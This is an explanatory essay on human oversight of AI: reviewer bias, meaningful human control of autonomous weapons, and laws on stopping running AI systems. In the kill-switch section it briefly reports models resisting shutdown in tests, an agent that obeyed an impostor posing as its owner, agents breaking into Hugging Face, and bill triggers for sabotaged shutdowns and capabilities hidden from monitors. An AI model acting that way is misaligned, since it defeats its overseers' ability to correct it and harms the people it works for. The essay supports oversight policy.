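Defenders of oversight can reply that most of the experiments tested people in poor conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first two resemble the authority and competence that Article 26 of the AI Act requires. The last goes further than Article 26. A triage nurse, for example, must want to find errors more than she wants to clear the waiting room.

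The European professionals had full power over their choices but did not meet the other conditions. They got no feedback on whether their choices were right, and in interviews they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. Better working conditions might have helped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong and ensuring that overrides do not count against them when managers measure output.

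In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux proposes treating overseers as democracies treat officials, on the assumption that they may be incompetent or biased. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms and make some decisions collectively, and courts could review what they did. A bank, for example, could require loan officers to give written reasons for overriding the software, and compare the overrides every month. If an officer overrode it mainly to help compatriots, each decision might look reasonable, but the monthly comparison would show the pattern. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre also want to move from individual oversight to a system that monitors outcomes, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025).

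Collective decisions help only if the overseers make different errors. Two officials who both see the software's score before reading the file may make the same mistake. An office would do better to have one of them read the file before seeing the score.

Other remedies aim to keep reviewers attentive and skilled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests deliberately making quick approval harder, monitoring reviewers for careless approvals, and having people alternate between working with and without AI. The World Economic Forum's article compares this alternation to the rule that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Of these remedies, alternation would probably help the Polish doctors most, but a hospital would lose some of the AI's benefit on the days they worked without it.

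Asking people to review fewer actions can also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires as an agent sends more actions for approval, and found that sending every action was less safe than sending a selection. This was a simulation, but its result agrees with the last row of the table above. However, the system must be able to recognise its doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

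Testing the overseers is the most direct way to answer the sceptics. Green proposed requiring a government agency to show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit it to public review, before adopting an algorithm. A hospital could give its nurses 400 old cases with known diagnoses, assign the wrong urgency level to 40 of them, and count how many errors the nurses catch and how many correct levels they change. Those counts would replace the invented rates in the calculation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants high-risk systems to need approval before use, and a regulator could ask for such test results then.

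A test beforehand will overstate how well the nurses perform, because they know that it is a test and one case in ten is wrong. Airports address this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check during ordinary shifts. A hospital could do the same with simulated patients, provided the software told staff that each one was simulated before a real patient had to wait.

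Testing overseers with planted errors requires a known right answer. In triage, later diagnoses supply one in most cases. A hospital whose nurses miss most of the planted errors should not count the nurses as a safeguard when it decides whether the software is safe enough to use. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that many decisions have no identifiable, unbiased true outcome, so it will be hard to prove in court that automation bias occurred. They also see a mismatch in the AI Act, which makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias even though the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that both provider and deployer have to take it into account.

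## Meaningful human control and the use of force

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began to call for "meaningful human control" over each attack. According to Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, the idea rested on the premises that machines should not apply force without any human control and that some kinds of human control are not good enough. For example, someone who presses "fire" because a computer signals it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

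Many governments preferred the phrase "meaningful human control" to the call for an outright ban. Abbink and colleagues explain that it allowed some autonomy in weapons, that diplomats could understand it without technical training, and that they could use it without defining "autonomy". But it did not specify what makes control meaningful.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility (summarised in Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, 2025). In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase fails the first condition, because the vase's value makes no difference to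 what he does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea of a mechanism from a person's mind to a whole system of people, software and machines.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and it must be possible to demonstrate and verify that it does. It doesn't matter how many devices or layers of software lie between a person and the final effect. One test is to change a relevant fact and ask whether the system's behaviour would change too. A system that would fire a missile at a building whether it was a barracks or a hospital fails this test, because it does not respond to the strongest reason against striking a hospital.

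The second condition is tracing. At least one person who helped to design, program, deploy or operate the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer who knows how a weapon fails but has good reason to think that its use is entirely the army's responsibility does not satisfy this condition, and a general who accepts all the blame but has no means of learning how the weapon works does not satisfy it either.

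Neither condition requires anyone to approve an attack or to watch the weapon.

### A Patriot crew and an unwatched gun

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an enemy missile, and the plane had not answered the battery's identification signal. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that the battery crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

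People made the final decision, but the process failed the tracking condition. The most important reason not to fire was that the plane was friendly, and nothing on the crew's screen or in their procedures allowed that fact to influence their decision. The crew also had little chance to understand how the computer might misclassify a plane. Tracing would have failed completely if the engineers assumed that crews would catch false alarms while the commanders assumed that the engineers had ruled them out. Nobody would then have understood both the danger and their own responsibility for it.

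A weapon that nobody is watching can satisfy both conditions. Many warships have guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Suppose a captain checks that no friendly aircraft will come within range for the next twenty minutes, switches on such a gun and sends everyone below deck. The gun fires only at objects that fly low over the water and much faster than any airliner. A stray airliner would not set it off, so the gun's settings reflect the main reason for holding fire. The captain knows from studying the test results that a fast friendly jet could trigger the gun, which is why she checked the flight plans. She also knows that she will have to answer for any mistake.

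The operator's control over the gun lasts only as long as the facts she checked remain true. If she forgets to switch the gun off and a friendly jet arrives an hour later, the gun will fire at it.

Current military practice is usually more cautious than this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Human operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene.

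A designer far from the battlefield can meet the philosophers' tracing condition. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter view that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. On this view, the user must understand both the weapon and its surroundings, and the weapon may have to work at human speed. This is the safer rule for attacks on land, because a designer cannot know which buildings will be full of civilians two years later.

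### What the US, the Red Cross and the nuclear powers have said

The US standard refers to judgment instead of control. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the UN weapons talks in 2018 that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander who decides to send a swarm of drones against a column of tanks may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves the individual targets.

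The directive's wording shares a weakness with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, because a design can allow people to exercise judgment without ensuring that they do. A separate provision requires those who use the weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The directive is also easy to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the memorandum aimed to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date.

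Congress could make the standard harder to remove. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department would have to ensure that personnel exercise this judgment, not just design weapons that allow it. The bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise such judgment, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not explain what this would involve.

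The ICRC starts from the existing law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and to take precautions. It argues that people must make these legal judgments and cannot delegate them to a machine. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when, so they must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active.

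A commander can do this only if the possibilities are few. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban weapons whose behaviour people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, as well as weapons that target people. The treaty would limit the targets, area, scale and running time of other autonomous weapons, and armed forces could use them only where there are no civilians. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

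The type of target matters because a military radar is always a military target, whereas a school becomes one only if, for example, soldiers move in. The school stops being one when they leave, but a sensor may still detect much the same shape and heat.

Governments have made more specific commitments about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's bill would bar the US military from letting AI make that decision.

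The 2022 promise is the strongest of these because the word "informing" extends it beyond the final decision. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. If software had replaced Petrov and passed the warning on, the Soviet leaders would still have made the launch decision, but with false information and only minutes to check it. A rule that covers only the final decision would allow this arrangement.

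| Standard | What it requires of people | Software that only suggests targets | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US directive of 2023 | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Not covered unless it counts as part of a weapon system | Pentagon policy |
| Senate committee's bill | Personnel must exercise that judgment | Covered when the military plans attacks | None unless enacted |
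| ICRC's proposed treaty | Supervision and timely intervention, along with bans and limits | Outside the position paper's scope | None unless states adopt it |
| Nuclear statement of 2022 | Human control over actions that inform or carry out a decision | Covered if critical to a nuclear decision | Political commitment |

### What Geneva decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2025 the chair's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned that the world was about to cross a "moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own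 (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states in favour. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already governs these weapons.

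Because the convention works by consensus, a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the last night. By about 2 a.m., supporters of a treaty had dropped their demand that the result be binding. The draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, although by this account it was Russia that rejected the last compromise.

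On 21 November the conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. It did not decide whether the instrument will be binding, whether it will prohibit anything or what kind of human control it will require. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

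Russia's argument about existing law is partly right. The ICRC agrees that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons and prohibits those that people cannot reliably direct at a military target. But states disagree about what this law requires of a commander who activates a weapon and leaves it to choose among targets. A treaty could settle that question. It could also go beyond existing law, as did the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had used them widely.

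Løvold thinks the treaty's supporters will now have to pursue it outside the convention. Opponents of landmines did this in the 1990s and won a ban in 1997, but neither the United States nor Russia joined it.

### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, a Palantir military system that uses AI, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

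AI's role in the strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

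A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but an officer may have had longer than that to consider the school. Fifty teams working in parallel could each have spent 72 minutes on a target, and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. The investigators would need to establish how long the person who approved this strike had, what that person saw and whether they could have delayed it.

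More time would not have helped if the officer had no new information. Suppose a database still listed the school as part of a military base, and the officer carefully compared the proposed target with the database and found that they matched. The officer would have approved the strike whether the building held soldiers or children, so the process would fail the tracking condition even if the decision took an hour. It would also fail without AI, if a clerk had copied the target from the same database. Speed makes this worse mainly because it leaves no time to order a new photograph or call someone who knows the area.

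The reported warnings would point to a different failure. If someone told the targeting staff that the information was out of date and nobody acted on it, a person in the system understood the danger. The strike would then be easier to trace to someone who knew enough to be responsible, but the system would still not have responded to the reason not to strike. An organisation can therefore satisfy the tracing condition and fail the tracking condition in the same strike.

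Most of the proposed rules on autonomous weapons would not apply to such a case. If a person made the final decision, Maven did not select and attack the school without human intervention. The ICRC's paper excludes tools that help people decide, and the US directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The general law of war still applies, including the duty to take feasible precautions to verify a target. The Senate committee's bill would also apply to future planning of this kind, but the Pentagon could argue that an officer's approval was an appropriate level of judgment.

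### Whether the standard is too vague

Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. They also note that the term has no universally accepted definition and is not part of the law of war. The philosophers' conditions remove only some of the ambiguity. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, but two commanders may disagree about which reasons are relevant or how much they count. This is a serious problem if a soldier could go to prison for misjudging them.

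The usual reply to the objection that "meaningful human control" is too vague is that law routinely relies on open standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, though no statute lists the right speed for every bend and weather condition. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. The rule sets no ratio, yet armed forces, including those of the United States, train their officers to apply it. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more precise than "meaningful human control", so vagueness is a poor reason to prefer the American wording.

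The comparison with reasonable care is weaker in one respect. Courts made that standard specific by deciding a great many accident cases, but they seldom review decisions about military targets, and the evidence is often secret. Nearly nine months after the war in Iran began, the public still did not have the Pentagon's findings on Minab. An open standard for weapons would therefore stay vague much longer than one for drivers.

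Negotiators could combine the standard of meaningful human control with fixed limits. A 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposed controls on how armed forces use a weapon, on the environment they use it in, and on how people interact with it. For example, a rule might allow a weapon to operate for at most thirty minutes, within a marked area that civilians have left. Soldiers can follow such a rule without having to decide what counts as meaningful control. The open standard would then apply mainly to the people who design weapons, buy them and set procedures for their use, because they have months to consider it.

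Those people could also measure tracking by planting errors in the files a targeting team reviews, much as a hospital could test its triage nurses. For example, ten of the files might contain a recent photograph of children in the yard of a supposed barracks. States would still have to agree on how many of those ten strikes a team must refuse, but a team that approved nine would fail any plausible standard, even though a person had made every decision.

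## The power to stop a running system

Someone must still be able to stop an AI system when reviewers miss its errors. Laws and bills often describe this ability as a stop button or a kill switch, but a button works only if someone presses it. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

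Oren Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, uses this accident in *The Law of Stop* to argue that the law must provide more than a technical means of stopping a machine. Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes a problem of authority, evidence and responsibility look like an engineering problem.

### Four questions

Perez asks four questions about any power to stop a system: what someone can actually stop, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The answers are simple for an escalator, where the button halts the whole machine, anyone present may press it, and a bystander can see the danger without training.

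A chemical plant is harder to stop safely, because cutting its power suddenly can cause the gas leak that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a set order, but the worker who first smells gas may not be one of them. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

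Several firms may each control part of an AI agent system. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to tools such as email, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Suppose the employer with the forty-second recruiting agent discovers that the agent is rejecting older nurses. The employer can cut off the agent's email, but the program may find another channel. The model's provider can stop the model from answering, but other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Neither the employer nor the provider can recall the rejections already in people's inboxes.

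Perez also distinguishes the model, which only produces output, from the ordinary program that turns the output into actions. Whoever controls the program can revoke a password or close an account regardless of what the model outputs. Relying on this control is safer than relying on the model to cooperate, since some models have resisted shutdown in tests.

The program also needs to check who is giving the order. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to delete its files, hand over its administrative privileges and shut itself down.

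### What existing laws require

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international texts, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. Three apply to a running system: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four (two Chinese measures, South Korea's AI Framework Act and California's AI Transparency Act) apply to a service or to someone's use of it. For example, the Californian law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

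The count somewhat understates how much the law covers, because thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots and several others are voluntary standards or company policies that could not bind anyone. But the seven binding instruments also leave large gaps.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state, but the Act does not define a safe state. For the triage software in the earlier example, it might mean that the current queue stays on the screen while the nurses take over, because a blank screen would leave them with no record of who was waiting. The Act also leaves open what evidence should lead someone to press the button.

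Under Article 26(5), the hospital must suspend its use of the software when it has reason to suspect a risk, but it judges for itself whether it has such a reason. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger. The hospital must rely largely on the provider's instructions, and it usually cannot inspect the model. If it suspends its use, it has no say in whether other hospitals keep using the software.

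National authorities have wider powers. They can act under Article 79 against risky systems that break the Act's rules, and under Article 82 against systems that comply but are still dangerous. Perez classes these as powers over the market, because no authority may invoke the stop button. This slightly understates them, since the Act defines a recall to include "disabling the use" of a system, as Perez acknowledges. A recall order can therefore apply to software that a hospital is already running. The more serious weakness is that the process is slow. Under Article 79, the authority must first evaluate the system and then give the company up to fifteen working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority may step in only if the company fails to act, and an emergency department could have seen thousands of patients by then.

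Article 93(1)(c) of the Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's oversight duties. No other binding provision in the survey applies to these models. Many products may depend on one model, so an order against a faulty model could also disable a lot of harmless software.

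South Korea's informatization law comes closest to giving a government the power to shut down a running AI system in an emergency. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that firms build in a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use one it never installed. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in an emergency, since each agency could wait for another to act. South Korea's newer AI law merely funds research into how to implement the shutdown.

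Perez considers Vietnam's allocation of responsibility the most complete of any national law in the survey. Under Article 12, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system and notifying the authorities, who may also require a suspension or recall. These provisions apply only after an incident. A transitional rule lets the authorities request the suspension of a system that was running before the law took effect if they determine that it risks causing serious harm. There is no obvious reason to limit this preventive power to older systems.

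China's rules mainly concern information. Under measures from 2023, a generative AI provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop producing it, and regulators may suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Rules on humanlike chatbots, in force since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop the service, and to store the records. No other enacted instrument in the survey specifies what a firm must preserve when it stops a system. The omission is surprising, because investigators may never learn why a system failed if the shutdown destroys its logs.

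| Provision | Who decides | What justifies a stop | What stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The overseer | Not specified | The high-risk system being overseen |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to suspect a risk | The deployer's own use |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | A national authority | An evaluation that finds a risk | Sales, and use if there is a recall |
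| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | The Commission's view that it is necessary | A general-purpose model's availability |
| South Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer, the provider or an authority | A serious incident | The running system |
| China, measures of 2023 and 2026 | The provider or regulators | Illegal content, a security threat or refusal to correct a violation | The service |

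### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses run by a nonprofit. It contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of definitions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the definitions to the other 1,400. Perez settled the models' disagreements by rules fixed beforehand and decided the hardest cases personally. Excluding incidents in which AI was only incidental left 1,213.

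Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents Perez examined, or 80%. In 340 of these, a stop was available but unused. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, because nobody had built the necessary technology or nobody had the legal authority to use or require it. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle.

Legal authority to stop the system was missing in 506 of the 632 cases, and the technical means were missing in the other 126. The first group includes COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. But legal authority may not have been missing in this case. Wisconsin's highest court heard a challenge in 2016 and let judges keep using the scores, with warnings. If the court could have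 forbidden the scores, it had the power to stop their use and chose not to. Perez accepts that it can be hard to tell whether the power to stop a system was absent or just unused.

Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops, and only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay after it began producing racist posts in 2016, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes.

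A stop was possible but absent in 35 cases involving agentic systems, which act by themselves. In 30 of these cases, the missing element was technical. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky. A law authorising someone to stop the car would not have helped, because no existing device could have recognised the danger in time. Perez's definition of "agentic" includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, which account for 23 of the 30 technical cases. Only six involved software agents. The finding is a good reason to require better stopping mechanisms on machines that move, but six cases are too few to show what is usually missing when a software agent misuses a company's email or payment system.

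The overall result depends heavily on deepfakes and other AI-made content that spreads through online platforms. Under the coding rules, these cases count as legal gaps because the main problem was that no one had a legal duty to act and victims had no remedy that works across borders. But the rules also state that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance, and a coder who gave this more weight would count many of the cases as technical gaps. The content falls mainly under informational, economic and societal harms, which account for 493 of the 506 legal gaps. Reclassifying 191 of these as technical would make technical gaps the majority.

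The study has other limits. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

The 80% figure is also not an estimate of how often people fail to stop dangerous AI, because the database mostly records things that went wrong. If a company quietly switches off a system before it hurts anyone, the case is less likely to be recorded. The definition of a stop also excludes shutdowns that come after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping centre hit a small child and went back to its patrol. The centre withdrew its robots within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop.

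### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government stopped an advanced AI system without a law designed for that purpose. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure firms. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

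On Perez's first question, Anthropic could easily cut off access, but it could not limit the cutoff to the people the order covered. As a result, a directive about foreigners also cut off Americans, including defenders taking part in a programme that Anthropic ran with the government.

It is less clear who may stop the models. The directive is unpublished and its legal basis is unstated. An executive order signed a week earlier had expressly declined to authorise mandatory government approval of new models. The directive covered only foreign nationals, so the wider withdrawal was formally Anthropic's own decision, although the company had little choice.

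The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards as evidence, but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. No rule specified how dangerous a bypass had to be before the government could act.

Perez sees the dispute as mainly about whose knowledge counts. The government's assessment prevailed at first, and no law gave an independent evaluator a role in the decision. Anthropic's expertise mattered more in ending the stop. The company trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block the demonstrated bypass. Access then returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez notes that current laws contain almost nothing about this kind of gradual reopening.

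Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified. Losing the models for nineteen days was worth it if the bypass would have helped people attack hospitals or power grids. Anthropic maintained that attackers could have got the same help from other models, in which case the order disrupted a great many people for little benefit. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

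### Two American proposals

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have applied to developers of very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to be able to promptly shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. They would also have had to describe in advance when they would do so, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances. The bill would not have let officials order a shutdown directly. Newsom objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risk of their uses.

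The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would create the power that SB 1047 lacked. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. According to its sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against the Anthropic models because it had no better option.

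The bill would cover a company that offers others an AI system if developing the system used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue test would leave out a new company with a powerful model and few customers. The Department of Homeland Security could close that gap when it updates these definitions, which it would have to do every year.

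Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order any of these measures in proportion to the severity of an incident. Companies would have fifteen days to report an incident.

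The secretary could give such an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
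- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The list may not cover the two events that the sponsors cite as reasons for the bill. In June, the government had evidence that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had shown that anyone had died or that the model had hidden anything. Officials would have had to argue that a model that helps an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. In the other event, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, and the bill excludes "structured testing".

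The bill is stronger on what happens after an order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry (the data recorded while it runs). It would also have to warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would have to verify. SB 1047 had no rule on preserving evidence. Neither bill specifies the sequence in which a company should carry out the measures.

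A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That would hurt a firm that only just met the revenue test, but a firm with $10 billion in annual sales takes in about $27 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than comply. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he will be better placed to promote a new version if this one fails.

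In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried a faster route with a separate bill that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026). Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, another Republican, refused. Senators of both parties had expected such an outcome. Mark Warner, a Democrat, predicts in Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that Congress will do nothing until it has "a holy heck moment".

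### Too few stops or too many

The people best placed to stop a system often have reasons not to. A company loses revenue when it withdraws a product, and an employee who halts it over a false alarm may have to explain the cost. People may fail to stop a system even when they have a clear duty to do so and a working control. Perez cites research showing that pilots who approach a runway too fast or at the wrong height abandon the landing in only about 3% of cases, although the rules require it. If AI companies behave similarly, an outside authority with the power to order a stop could prevent a good deal of harm.

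The power to stop AI systems can also be used on the wrong one. Washington's transit agency once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled someone. Stopping an AI system may be more dangerous than stopping an escalator. It could leave a hospital without its triage software on a busy night, or a power company without the system that balances its grid.

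Officials might also use a stop power for political ends, such as against a company that has criticised them or a chatbot that gives unwelcome answers. In China, providers must stop generating illegal content, which includes calls to overthrow the socialist system. The AI Kill Switch Act has a different purpose, but its fourth trigger doesn't require any harm. If an AI model pursued a trivial goal of its own, a hostile secretary could use that as a pretext to stop it. The order would have to be proportionate, but the secretary would be the first to decide whether it was.

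The bill's protections against abuse are rather slow. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The order would have no expiry date. The secretary would have to report the reasons for it to Congress, but not to the company or the public.

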